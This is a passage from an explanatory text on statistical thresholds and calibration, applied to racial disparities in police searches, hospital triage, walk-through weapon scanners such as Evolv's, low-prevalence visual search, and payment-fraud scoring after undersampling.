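If hit rates can't reveal the threshold, perhaps a researcher can estimate it together with the risk distribution. Simoiu and colleagues designed the threshold test to do this. Their model of a stop has three steps:

1. The officer weighs up everything visible, such as the driver's age, behaviour and surroundings, and arrives at a probability p that the driver has contraband.
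2. The officer searches if p is at least t, a threshold that may differ by race and by police department.
3. A search finds contraband with probability p.

A group's search rate is the share of its risk distribution above the threshold t, and its hit rate is the mean of that part. Police records contain both rates, but not t, the base rate φ or the separation δ. The researcher looks for values of these three that reproduce the recorded rates in every group and department. The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and uses the data to narrow it. It doesn't need a record of what the officer saw, because anything that made one driver look riskier than another is already part of the spread of the risk p.

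The first version modeled risk with beta distributions. Simoiu and colleagues applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina.

| Driver | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |

Black and white drivers had similar hit rates, but the estimated threshold for Black drivers was less than half that for white drivers. In Raleigh, officers found contraband more often when they searched Black drivers (16%) than white drivers (13%), yet the estimated threshold was lower for Black drivers (6% versus 9%). Under the test's model, the hit rate was higher because a larger group of Black drivers had a high risk of carrying contraband. Simoiu and colleagues found a plausible reason for this. Stops of Black drivers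 were three times as likely as stops of white drivers to lead to a search prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband, and such searches succeed unusually often.

*A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops across the United States* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2017) found a similar result in national data. When state patrols searched drivers, the hit rate was 28% for both white and Black drivers and 22% for Hispanic drivers. The estimated thresholds were 20% for white drivers, 16% for Black drivers and 14% for Hispanic drivers. After Colorado and Washington legalized marijuana, officers searched far fewer drivers of every race, but the thresholds for Black and Hispanic drivers stayed below those for white drivers.

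### Stops in New York

The test is slow with a beta distribution because the software has to calculate the share of people above t, their mean risk and the derivatives of both many thousands of times, and each calculation is slow. Pierson and colleagues replaced the beta distribution with the discriminant distribution, for which the same quantities are areas under normal curves. On data from New York's pedestrian stops from 2008 to 2012, this cut the time to fit the model of frisks from 5,977 seconds to 42, a 143-fold speed-up, and the time to fit the model of stops from more than four hours to under four minutes, a 77-fold speed-up. For frisks, the thresholds from the two versions had a correlation of 0.95, so the change of distribution had little effect on which precincts and groups had low thresholds.

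The decision to stop someone is harder to analyse than the decision to frisk them, because police keep no record of the people they don't stop. Pierson and colleagues assumed that officers were equally likely to encounter everyone living in a precinct, and used Census figures for its racial composition. If a group's share of the stops exceeded its share of the residents, they inferred that more of its members were above the threshold. They limited this analysis to about 723,000 stops for suspected possession of a weapon.

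The estimated thresholds were about 6% for white pedestrians, 2% for Hispanic pedestrians and 1% for Black pedestrians. Under the cost rule, these thresholds imply that officers acted as though finding one more weapon justified 16 fruitless stops of white people, 49 of Hispanic people or 99 of Black people.

The Census assumption is doubtful in a city where many people spend the day far from home. Pierson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, varying the white share of each precinct's population from half to twice its original value. The threshold stayed between 5.7% and 6.1% for white pedestrians, between 1.8% and 2.1% for Hispanic pedestrians, and between 0.8% and 1.2% for Black pedestrians. Officers might also have had a lower threshold in situations where they met more Black people, such as at night, but the racial differences remained when the researchers split the data by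 year, time of day, age and sex.

A placebo test checks for differences where none should exist. When the researchers replaced race with the day of the week in the frisk model, the thresholds were nearly equal. They could not run this test for stops, because the people officers encounter on different days or in different months are too alike for the model to work.

Part of the New York result does not depend on the model. A threshold cannot exceed the hit rate, so the average threshold for Black pedestrians was at most about 2.5%, however their risks were distributed. The hit rate for white pedestrians allows any threshold up to 11%, so the estimate near 6% depends on the model.

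The exact thresholds are also less certain than their order. In simulations of frisks, random variation in the threshold from one stop to the next made the estimates too low, although the racial gap persisted. Real officers' thresholds probably vary a good deal. In the regression described earlier, 43% of New York's weapon stops had an estimated chance of success below 1%. That is hard to reconcile with officers never stopping anyone below a fixed threshold, even one that differs between precincts.

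### Two observed rates, three unknowns

The main objection to the threshold test is that it estimates three parameters, φ, δ and t, from only two observed rates, the search rate and the hit rate. Across the North Carolina departments, officers searched 4.1% of drivers and found contraband in 29% of searches. In the equal-variance normal model, each row of the following table reproduces both rates exactly.

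| Separation δ | Base rate φ | Threshold t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2% | 20% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 12% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.3% |

A 29% hit rate shows that officers are selective if they can barely tell guilty drivers from innocent ones, but that they search on slight suspicion if they can easily tell the two apart. Simoiu and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary groups of drivers, red and blue. Officers search 71% of red drivers with a hit rate of 39%, and 64% of blue drivers with a hit rate of 44%. One pair of risk distributions fits these figures with search thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers. Another pair fits them equally well with thresholds of 30% for red and 25% for blue, which reverses the direction of the discrimination.

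The threshold test gets around this problem by linking groups and departments. On the log-odds scale, each group's base rate in a department is the sum of a group effect and a department effect. So if white drivers carry contraband more often in one department than in another, Black drivers must too, by the same amount in log-odds. The spread of the risks follows a similar rule. With four groups and 100 departments, the two rules reduce the number of unknowns from 1,200 to 606, which is fewer than the 800 observed rates. With only two groups, the unknowns would still outnumber the observed rates, however many departments there were.

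The New York stop model has less data to constrain it. For three racial groups, each precinct provides five independent figures (three hit rates and two shares of the stops, since the third share follows from the other two). But each precinct also adds five unknowns (three thresholds and two precinct effects). No figures are left over to estimate the differences between the groups' risk distributions, so the result depends partly on the ranges the researchers assumed were plausible at the start.

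It is hard to check whether the linking rules are true. A model can reproduce the recorded rates closely, as this one does, and still have the wrong thresholds, because other combinations would reproduce them too. The rules would fail if, for example, officers in some departments knew Black neighbourhoods well and officers in others did not. Goel, who helped to create the test, writes with Gaebler that its estimates "are not identified by the data alone" and are sensitive to the form of the model.

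The estimated thresholds also depend on which searches are counted. When Simoiu and colleagues included only searches for which officers claimed probable cause, the threshold rose from 15% to 40% for white drivers and from 6% to 21% for Hispanic drivers, but only from 7% to 8% for Black drivers. White drivers still faced the highest threshold, but the gaps between groups were much wider. The North Carolina records also don't give the suspected offence. If officers more often suspected Black drivers of carrying something dangerous, the cost rule would justify a lower threshold for those searches.

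Researchers can make up for missing data with further assumptions. *The Cross-Context Threshold Test* compares stops made at the same time of evening in daylight and in darkness, because officers should find it harder to see a person's race after sunset. It assumes that a group's risk distribution is the same in both conditions and that officers' thresholds are no higher in the dark. In simulations with known thresholds, it detected more of the biased precincts than the standard test but estimated the thresholds less accurately. The paper attributes the standard test's missed detections to its flexibility, which let it fit different day and night distributions where the true ones were identical.

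### A test with fewer assumptions

Gaebler and Goel sought to determine only which group faces the lower threshold, without estimating the threshold itself. Their robust outcome test compares how often officers search each group and how often those searches find contraband. If officers search one group more often than another, and those searches find contraband less often, the test indicates discrimination against that group. If the group searched more often also has the higher rate of contraband finds, the result is inconclusive.

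The test is correct whenever the groups' risks satisfy a monotonicity condition. Among people with a given risk, the share who are Black must either always rise or always fall as the risk increases. One group's risks are then higher than the other's throughout the distribution.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose officers search Black drivers more often and with less success, but their threshold for Black drivers is at least as high as for white drivers. If Black drivers are the lower-risk group, a smaller share of them are above any given threshold, so officers could not be searching them more often. If Black drivers are the higher-risk group, those above any given threshold have a higher average risk, and a higher threshold would only increase it, so searches of Black drivers could not be less successful. Both cases contradict the recorded rates, so the threshold for Black drivers must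 be lower.

In the equal-variance normal model, the condition holds exactly when the separation δ is the same for both groups, whatever their base rates. If δ differs, the test can fail. Suppose two groups each have a base rate of 10% and officers search everyone above a 10% risk. They search 35% of the group with an AUC of 0.76, with a hit rate of 20%, and 23% of the group with an AUC of 0.92, with a hit rate of 37%. The robust test would indicate discrimination against the first group, even though officers apply the same threshold to both.

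This could happen in policing if, as Simoiu and colleagues suggest, innocent members of a minority who expect discrimination may behave as nervously as guilty people, making the two harder to distinguish. Gaebler and Goel answer that a large difference in separation may itself be suspicious, because officials can hide discrimination by ignoring evidence that would clear people. They also found that the condition held approximately in data on loans, bar exams, reoffending and police stops. When they simulated double standards using the same data, the robust test was nearly always right when it was conclusive. But they estimated risk from recorded information, which would not reveal a difference in how well officers read people's behaviour.

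Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million stops that 56 California law enforcement agencies made in 2022. It indicated discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test would have indicated that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people.

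The same comparison shows which of the earlier findings depend on the threshold model. In North Carolina, Black and Hispanic drivers had higher search rates and lower hit rates than white drivers, so the robust test also indicates that they faced lower thresholds. Among the 100 departments, search rates and hit rates both pointed to discrimination against Black drivers in 57 and against white drivers in one. They conflicted in the other 42, including Raleigh. They also conflicted in the national figures for Black drivers, whose hit rate equalled that of white drivers. For Raleigh and the national figures, the evidence of a double standard comes from the fitted risk distributions.

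### Successive decisions in a hospital

A police officer may stop someone, frisk them and then search them, learning more each time. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (Sadhuka, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended the threshold test to such sequences of decisions and applied it to emergency medicine. Doctors send some emergency patients home, admit some to hospital and move the most serious cases to intensive care. The outcome is death in hospital, which the records don't show for anyone sent home.

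At each stage, the model gives a patient a discriminant distribution of possible risks. Its mean depends on recorded facts such as blood pressure and the main complaint, and its spread allows for signs the doctor saw but nobody recorded, such as slurred speech. A patient goes to hospital if the risk exceeds one threshold and to intensive care if it exceeds a higher one. New information, such as the patient's age in this dataset, can change the risk after admission.

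In simulated data, where the researchers knew what would have happened to every patient, the model's AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the best ordinary regression. Calibration improved more, with an average error of 4 percentage points instead of 16. The ordinary regressions were either trained only on patients with known outcomes, trained with everyone else counted as a survivor, or trained to predict admission to intensive care instead of death.

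Sadhuka and colleagues then fitted the model to about 425,000 emergency visits at a Boston hospital. The estimated threshold for intensive care was a 5.1% risk of death for women and 4.5% for men. For hospital admission, it was 0.43% for women and 0.32% for men. Here the higher threshold disadvantages women, who had to be at slightly greater risk than men to receive the same care.

The recorded rates support the intensive-care result. Doctors sent 5.7% of women and 8.0% of men to intensive care, where 13.1% of the women and 12.4% of the men died. A higher threshold for women would produce this combination of lower admission and higher mortality. The evidence on ordinary admission is weaker, because women were admitted less often (46% against 52%) but their hospital death rate was also slightly lower (0.5% against 0.6%).

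Sadhuka and colleagues call the differences small and do not attribute them to bias. Women may have arrived more often when intensive care was nearly full, for example, and the records don't include how many beds were free. Intensive care also complicates the inference because it can prevent the death that the model predicts, whereas a search doesn't change whether someone was carrying a gun. If intensive care saved more men than women at the same initial risk, men's mortality would be lower and the model could estimate a lower threshold for them even if doctors had treated both sexes alike.

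## Walk-through weapon scanners in a subway and a hospital

A guard beside a weapon scanner has little to go on except whether the alarm sounds, while a police officer or a doctor can weigh many signs before acting. One widely used scanner is the Express, made by Evolv Technologies of Massachusetts. Ferguson (2024) writes in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the machine uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects on people walking through. Evolv advertised it as needing fewer staff than a metal detector, because people don't have to stop or empty their pockets.

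### One alarm, two scores

The signal inside the machine can take many values, but the alarm sorts people into only two groups. Each group has one calibrated score, which is the share of its members who have a weapon:

- chance of a weapon given an alarm = φ × recall ÷ share of people who set off the alarm
- chance of a weapon given silence = φ × (1 − recall) ÷ share of people who don't

Here φ is the base rate, and the first score is the hit rate.

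Guards search people after an alarm, so the risk score for an alarm is easy to measure. The score for no alarm is rarely known, because nobody searches the people who don't set off the scanner. This is an extreme case of the selective labels problem, since all the missing outcomes belong to that one score.

### The subway pilot

In the summer of 2024, New York police tested Evolv scanners at 20 subway stations over 30 days. According to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*, the police released the results in a four-sentence statement. The 2,749 scans produced 118 false positives and found 12 knives and no guns. The police declined to say whether the knives were illegal or permitted tools, such as pocket knives.

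The published false positive rate of 4.29% is the share of all scans that were false alarms (118 of 2,749). The usual definition divides by the number of people without weapons instead, which raises the rate only to 4.31% (if the scanners missed nobody), because nearly everyone was unarmed. If each knife set off one alarm, 118 of the 130 alarms, or 91%, were false, though a reader could easily take the published rate to mean that only about 4% were.

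The hit rate was therefore 9%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 15%. If the police were looking for illegal weapons and all 12 knives were legal, the hit rate was zero.

The other 2,619 scans produced no alert, and the police did not report what those riders were carrying. The table shows what the absence of an alert would imply at three assumed levels of recall.

| Assumed recall for knives | Knives missed | Chance of a knife given silence | Share of riders with a knife |
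|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 60% | 8 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 25% | 36 | 1.4% | 1.7% |

All three rows fit the published results equally well. Police could have distinguished between them by searching a random sample of the riders who didn't set off the scanner, or by sending officers through with hidden knives. The second method needs far fewer people, because if 0.05% of the riders who didn't set off the scanner had knives, police would have to search about 2,000 of them to find one.

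### What finding no guns implies

Zero guns in 2,749 scans does not mean that nobody on the subway carries one. Suppose a share r of riders have a gun that the scanner would detect. The chance of finding none in n independent scans is (1 − r)^n, which is close to e^(−nr) when r is small. The largest r that still gives at least a 5% chance of finding none satisfies

e^(−nr) = 0.05, so r = 2.996/n, or about 3/n

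By the rule of three, 2,749 scans give an upper 95% limit of 0.11% on the share of riders carrying a detectable gun, or about one in 900. The pilot is therefore compatible with anywhere from zero to about 4,400 detectable guns a day on a system with four million daily riders.

The limit applies only to guns the scanner can detect. If the scanner detects half of them, the limit for all guns doubles to 0.22%. The calculation also treats the people scanned as a random sample of riders, but someone with a gun had a strong reason to refuse the scan or use another entrance. The police statement didn't include the number of riders who refused.

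The count is much larger at airports. TSA (2025) reports that its officers intercepted 6,678 firearms at checkpoints in 2024, about 94% of them loaded. The TSA screened 904 million travellers that year, so officers found 7.4 firearms per million travellers, or one for every 135,000. *TSA Discovers Stunning Number of Firearms in 2024* (Wood, 2025) reports a rate of 7.8 per million for 2023.

If subway riders carried detectable guns at the airport rate, a pilot of 2,749 scans would have had a 2% chance of finding one. The police would have needed about 405,000 scans for a 95% chance.

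These rates count the guns that officers found, so they equal the base rate multiplied by recall. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked whether the lower rate in 2024 was good news or a cause for concern. The figures don't show which, because the rate would fall if fewer travellers brought guns or if officers missed more of them. The national average also hides large local differences. Officers intercepted 440 firearms at Atlanta's main airport in 2024, while TSA (2025) counted 42 handguns at all the airports in the New York City area.

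### Armed police at a Bronx hospital

New York already had results from a much larger trial when it announced the subway pilot. Jacobi Medical Center, a public hospital in the Bronx, had used Evolv scanners for seven months in 2022. Hell Gate obtained the results through a public records request and reported them in *NYC Has Tried AI Weapons Scanners Before* (2024). People passed through the scanners 194,000 times and set off about 51,000 alarms, more than one for every four passes.

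About 43,800 of the alarms were false. Another 7,027 came from law enforcement officers, who were presumably carrying their service weapons. Only 295 were for a weapon or other potential threat carried by anyone else: 24 guns, 139 knives and 132 items that the hospital recorded as "other".

The hit rate depends on what the hospital counts as a positive.

| Treatment of police officers | Positives found | Positives as a share of scans | Hit rate |
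|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as positives | 7,322 | 3.8% | 14% |
| Counted as false alarms | 295 | 0.15% | 0.58% |
| Excluded from scans and alarms | 295 | 0.16% | 0.67% |

Counting the police officers as positives makes the hit rate about 25 times as high as counting them as false alarms. Counting them as positives is reasonable for testing whether the machine can detect guns, since the officers carried them, but it is misleading for a hospital trying to keep out weapons, because the guards had no reason to stop the officers. The widely quoted figure that 85% of Jacobi's alarms were false is based on counting the officers as positives. If they are counted as false alarms, the figure rises to more than 99%.

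The last month of the trial shows how a change in police traffic can look like a change in accuracy. Scanners raised nearly 7,000 alarms in September 2022, and Hell Gate reports that 95% were false, compared with about 85% for the whole trial. But threats other than police weapons caused 0.45% of the September alarms, not far below the overall 0.58%. The main difference was that officers set off about 4.5% of alarms instead of 14%.

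The hospital could also have used the officers to measure recall. It knew that thousands of people with guns were walking through the scanners, and it could have counted how many passed without setting off an alarm. Hell Gate's figures include only the officers who set one off.

Daniel Schwarz of the New York Civil Liberties Union told Hell Gate that the weapons found were "essentially a coincidence". Taken literally, this means that people who set off the alarm were no more likely to have a weapon than people who didn't. In that case, 0.58% of the visitors who didn't set it off, about 820 people, would also have had one. That is plausible for seven months at a busy hospital, so the published figures don't disprove his claim. The same assumption is harder to believe for the subway, where it would mean that 9% of riders had knives.

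Even with perfect recall, an alarm at Jacobi would have been weak evidence of a weapon. The false positive rate was about 23%, so an alarm could be at most 4.3 times as likely for someone with a weapon as for someone without one. That ratio would have to be more than 600 for half the alarms to be correct at Jacobi's base rate. By the cost rule, searching everyone who set off the alarm made sense only if a missed weapon was at least 150 times as bad as a needless search.

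The odds that an alarm was correct were 15 times as high in the subway pilot as at Jacobi, again excluding alarms set off by police. Scans found weapons 2.9 times as often in the subway, while false alarms were 5.3 times as common at Jacobi. The subway's lower false alarm rate therefore explains more of the difference than its higher rate of finds. That lower rate may reflect a different sensitivity setting, newer software or the things people carry into a hospital, but neither the police nor the hospital published enough to tell.

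### Sensitivity settings and the regulator's complaint

Evolv's customers can choose how sensitive the scanner is. A higher setting detects more weapons and causes more false alarms. Hell Gate could not find out which setting Jacobi used.

The table uses the equal-variance normal model to suggest how much the setting could matter. It assumes a separation of 2 and a base rate of 0.2%, both invented. The false positive rates are similar to those in the subway, at Jacobi and at a school described below.

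| False positive rate | Recall | Chance of a weapon given an alarm | Chance of a weapon given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 61% | 2.8% | 0.08% |
| 23% | 90% | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 98% | 0.4% | 0.01% |

Both scores fall as sensitivity rises, although the base rate stays the same. The people who move from the silent group to the alarm group are riskier than the average silent person, so the risk among those who remain silent falls. They are also less risky than the people already setting off the alarm, so the share of alarms that find a weapon falls too. A customer who looks only at false alarms would choose the first row, where the scanner misses 39% of weapons.

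In November 2024 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, took action against Evolv for allegedly deceiving customers about this trade-off. The FTC alleged that Evolv had claimed its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. It also alleged that the scanners had missed weapons in schools while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles.

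In October 2022, for example, scanners at one school reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. Officials responded by raising the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. That figure must be a share of the people scanned, because if it were a share of the alarms, half the alarms would have been correct, by far the highest proportion at any site discussed here.

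Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023 to detect more knives, but told customers it would still miss some, cause more false alarms and perhaps require more staff. It also advised schools to divert harmless items manually, for example with conveyor belts. The FTC observed that this made the system more like the cheaper metal detectors it was supposed to improve on.

Evolv had also supported its claims with a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, which it promoted as fully independent. The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment and had worked with the centre to remove negative findings, according to a summary by Ferguson, a commissioner who supported the action. The settlement order prohibits misleading claims about detection, false alarms and test results, and lets certain schools cancel their contracts. It doesn't require Evolv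 to publish recall or false positive rates.

### People searching for rare targets

The base rate also affects airport screeners, who look at X-ray images and decide whether a bag needs a search. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for targets in an artificial version of baggage screening, and varied how often a target was present. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

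A searcher could miss rare targets because they get worse at telling targets from other objects or because they require more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate the two explanations. Each comparison was between searches in which 40–60% of images contained a target and searches in which 1–30% did. When targets were rarer, people required much more evidence, with an average threshold shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects, which is the separation in the normal model, did not change consistently.

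Some of this shift follows from the cost rule, since a lower base rate raises the matching cut-off on the signal. Suppose Wolfe's volunteers had a false positive rate of 7%, equal to their miss rate, when half the images contained a target. The separation would then be about 3. At a base rate of 1%, volunteers who considered misses and false alarms equally bad should have missed 53% of targets. If they considered a miss 99 times as bad, they should have kept the same cut-off and missed 7%. The observed 30% corresponds to treating a miss as about six times as bad as a false alarm, and that ratio is probably too low for a weapon on an aircraft.

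The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried remedies such as making people respond more slowly or search in pairs. The only remedy that increased the detection of rare targets was inserting short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people were told whether each answer was right. It also increased false alarms, as a lower threshold would. More recently, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that adding known targets to the search made the effect smaller.

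Trained airport screeners show the low-prevalence effect too, but its size at a real checkpoint is uncertain. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, which screeners seldom do. The smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which may be a sign of publication bias. Both findings suggest that laboratory results may overstate the effect.

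Real weapons are also far rarer than laboratory targets, which would tend to worsen the problem. Most of the studies used base rates of 2–5%, while TSA officers found one firearm for every 314,000 carry-on bags in 2024. The nearest evidence comes from a game in which players searched bags for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may have been harder to recognize.

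The effect could matter for walk-through scanners because a guard's search determines which alarms count as false. At Jacobi, guards found a threat other than a police weapon after only one alarm in 173. If that led some guards to search less carefully, they would have missed weapons the machine had detected, and the hospital would have recorded those alarms as false. Nobody seems to have tested this, and searching a person by hand differs from looking at images.

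### Could scanners deter people from carrying weapons?

New York's mayor at the time, Eric Adams, presented the subway scanners as a way to deter violence. If people leave their guns at home because they might be scanned, the scanner prevents harm without finding anything. A low share of its alarms would also be for guns, because deterrence lowers the base rate of gun carrying among the people scanned while harmless objects set off as many alarms as before.

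Deterrence would explain why the pilot found no guns, but so would missed guns, a low rate of carrying, or riders with guns using other entrances. Avoiding the scanners would have been easy, since the subway has 472 stations and thousands of entrances, according to a riders' group quoted by City Limits, a New York news site. The police averaged 92 scans a day, roughly one for every 44,000 daily riders.

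Scanning everyone would make avoidance harder, but Schwarz estimated that it would produce a million alarms a day, based on the alarm rate at Jacobi. At the subway pilot's lower rate, there would be about 190,000 a day, of which 172,000 would be false. The Legal Aid Society, which represents poor New Yorkers, warned that such alarms can cause panic (Fortune, 2024). Shortly before the city announced its plan, Evolv's chief executive told investors that the company did not consider subways a good use for its scanners.

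Some riders who spoke to City Limits still wanted the scanners. One of them, a construction worker who had once been stabbed, said that gun detectors would be a big help. Evolv says that its machines have scanned more than a billion people and that customers reported detecting 400,000 weapons in 2023. Those figures show that the scanners find many weapons, but they don't include missed weapons or false alarms. The two totals also cover different periods, so dividing one by the other would not give a base rate.

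Sales have kept growing since the FTC's action. Evolv added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026). Other makers have also had trouble with false alarms. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (November 2026) reported that Hempfield Area High School had switched off a CurvePoint system because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns. The school was one of several that had agreed to help train the system.

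A test of deterrence would need a different design from the subway pilot. The city could keep scanners at randomly chosen stations for months and compare violent crime there with violent crime at the other stations. It could also compare crime at nearby stations separately, since people with weapons might go there instead. Because violent crime on the subway is rare, even a large trial might not detect a modest effect.

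## Payment card fraud

Unlike a weapon scanner, a bank's fraud model gives each card payment a score, so the bank can treat a slightly suspicious payment differently from a very suspicious one. The bank also learns of much of the fraud it misses, because cardholders report payments they didn't make. But card fraud is so rare that calibrated scores can be high only if fraudulent payments look very different from ordinary ones.

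### Official fraud rates

The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank collect fraud figures from banks and other payment companies. Their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) counts 17.06 million fraudulent payments among the 111.05 billion made in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area, or about one in 6,500. Remote payments, such as online purchases, have a much higher fraud rate than payments at a terminal.

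| Card payments in 2024 | Fraud as a share of payments | Fraud as a share of value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.015% | 0.033% |
| Remote | 0.068% | 0.091% |
| At a terminal | 0.003% | 0.007% |

The rates by value are higher because the average fraudulent payment was €76, about twice the €36 average for all card payments. The EBA (2025) reports that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the law doesn't require strong customer authentication (a second check, such as a code or a fingerprint).

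The official figures cover only payments that went through, so they leave out fraud that banks blocked. If banks stop half of all fraud attempts, the base rate among attempted payments is about twice the official rate.

The rate has probably not risen much since. In the second half of 2025, people in the euro area made 47.8 billion card payments, according to the ECB (2026). SigmaLive's *Payment fraud losses surge 16% in Cyprus to €3.7m* gives about nine million frauds for the same area and period, across all means of payment. Even if all of them had involved cards, the rate would have been only 0.019%.

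Banks seldom share payment records, so many researchers use the same public dataset, *creditcard* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, 2015). It contains 284,807 payments that European cardholders made on two days in September 2013. Of these, 492 were fraudulent, a base rate of 0.17%. To protect confidentiality, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues replaced the original details with numerical combinations of them, known as principal components. Researchers can measure how well these components separate fraudulent from ordinary payments, but they can't tell what the components mean.

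The dataset's base rate is 11 times the official rate for 2024 and 2.5 times the official rate for remote payments. The dataset's payments predate the EU's 2020 requirement for strong authentication, which may explain part of the difference.

### Why developers discard legitimate payments

Algorithms that maximize accuracy tend to miss rare positives, so developers often delete legitimate payments at random before training, a method called undersampling. To balance this dataset, they would keep all 492 frauds but only 492 of the 284,315 legitimate payments, or about one in 578. Training is also faster on 984 payments than on 284,807.

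The resulting scores are right only for a population in which half of all payments are fraudulent. A payment whose signal is equally likely in either class gets a score of 50%, although its real risk is the base rate of 0.17%. A bank that flags everything above 50% is therefore treating a missed fraud as 578 times as bad as a false alarm. Under the equal-variance normal model with a separation of 3, this rule would catch 93% of frauds, but it would flag 68,000 of every million payments, only 2.4% of which would be fraudulent.

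Developers who also test the model on balanced data may not notice the problem, because recall and AUC are the same there as on real payments. In the example, however, the hit rate would be 93% on balanced test data and 2.4% on real payments.

### Correcting the scores

Bayes' rule shows how to undo the inflation. Let π be the share of frauds in the training data, φ their share among real payments, and LR the likelihood ratio of a payment's signal. Then:

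training odds = π/(1 − π) × LR

real odds = φ/(1 − φ) × LR

Random deletion makes legitimate payments fewer without changing the distribution of their signals, so LR is the same in both lines. Dividing the second line by the first gives the correction for a prior shift:

real odds = training odds × [φ/(1 − φ)] ÷ [π/(1 − π)]

The developer multiplies every score's odds by the ratio of the true prior odds to the training prior odds. This shifts all the log-odds by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking.

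In a 2015 paper with Reid Johnson, *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification*, the creators of the card dataset derived a version for undersampling. If the developer keeps each legitimate payment with probability β, the training odds are 1/β times too high. A score s therefore becomes

p = βs / (βs + 1 − s)

For the card dataset, β is 492/284,315, or 0.00173. A score of 0.99 has odds of 99 to 1. Multiplying 99 by β gives odds of 0.171, or a probability of 14.6%. So a payment that scores 0.99 on balanced data has only about a 15% chance of being fraudulent.

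The table shows what other scores would mean at two of the official rates if the signals were distributed in the same way.

| Score on balanced data | Card dataset (0.17%) | Remote payments, 2024 (0.068%) | All card payments, 2024 (0.015%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 15% | 6.3% | 1.5% |
| 0.999 | 63% | 40% | 13% |
| 0.9999 | 95% | 87% | 61% |

Near the top of the scale, the formula turns tiny differences between scores into large differences in probability, which is a problem when the model is trained on so few payments. A score of 0.999 requires a signal 999 times as likely for a fraud as for a legitimate payment, and at most one legitimate payment in 999 can have a signal that strong. A sample of 492 legitimate payments may well contain none, so the model has little basis for distinguishing a score of 0.99 from one of 0.999. The formula corrects for the base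 rate but not for errors in the estimated likelihood ratio.

In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) credits the 2015 paper with establishing that undersampling harms calibration, and measures the harm in two kinds of tree-based model. Liu calculated the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies on five public datasets, none of them on card payments. Undersampling raised this gap from 5.2 percentage points to 18.6. In the most unbalanced dataset, with 70 negatives for every positive, it rose from 0.8 points to 39.5.

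Liu attributes that extreme result mainly to the tiny training set of about 50 cases, because a control sample of the same size produced almost the same gap. But the control sample was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of sample size from that of the wrong base rate. The wrong base rate alone could explain the result. A model that learned nothing from balanced data would score everyone at 50%, almost 49 points too high when 1.4% of cases are positive.

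The prior-shift formula works only for random deletion or duplication. A popular alternative called SMOTE creates artificial positives by interpolating between real ones. When Liu applied the formula to boosted trees trained with SMOTE, the average gap went from 9.0 points to 9.6, not a significant change. Liu's explanation is that interpolation alters the positives' signals as well as their number. SMOTE had also inflated the scores very little, so the formula may have corrected for more inflation than there was.

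The alternative is to recalibrate by fitting a curve that converts scores into observed frequencies, using data held out from training. In the same test, recalibration reduced the gap to 2.6 points. It requires a suitable curve and labelled payments in their natural proportions. *Platt scaling*, a common choice, fits a logistic regression to the model's predictions. *Using Platt's Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* examines the method's limitations.

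If the regression in the formula above uses the raw scores, equal steps in the score always produce equal steps in the log-odds. But the correct log-odds rise by only 0.4 between scores of 0.50 and 0.60, and by 2.5 between 0.89 and 0.99. A straight line fits one of these ranges badly, and a bank cares most about the higher one. Using the log-odds of the scores as the input avoids this problem.

### Declining, reviewing and passing payments

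Corrected scores can still be high if the separation is large enough. With the card dataset's base rate and an assumed separation of 3, the median legitimate payment has a risk of 0.002% and the median fraud 13%. The frauds' scores form a long upper tail, which a bank can divide into bands. The table shows one way to divide a million payments.

| Calibrated score | Action | Payments | Frauds | Share fraudulent |
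|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Decline | 610 | 462 | 76% |
| 5% to 50% | Review | 4,657 | 645 | 14% |
| Below 5% | Pass | 994,733 | 620 | 0.06% |

The bank would decline or review only 0.5% of payments, but these would include 64% of the frauds. It would decline 148 legitimate payments, or about one in 6,700.

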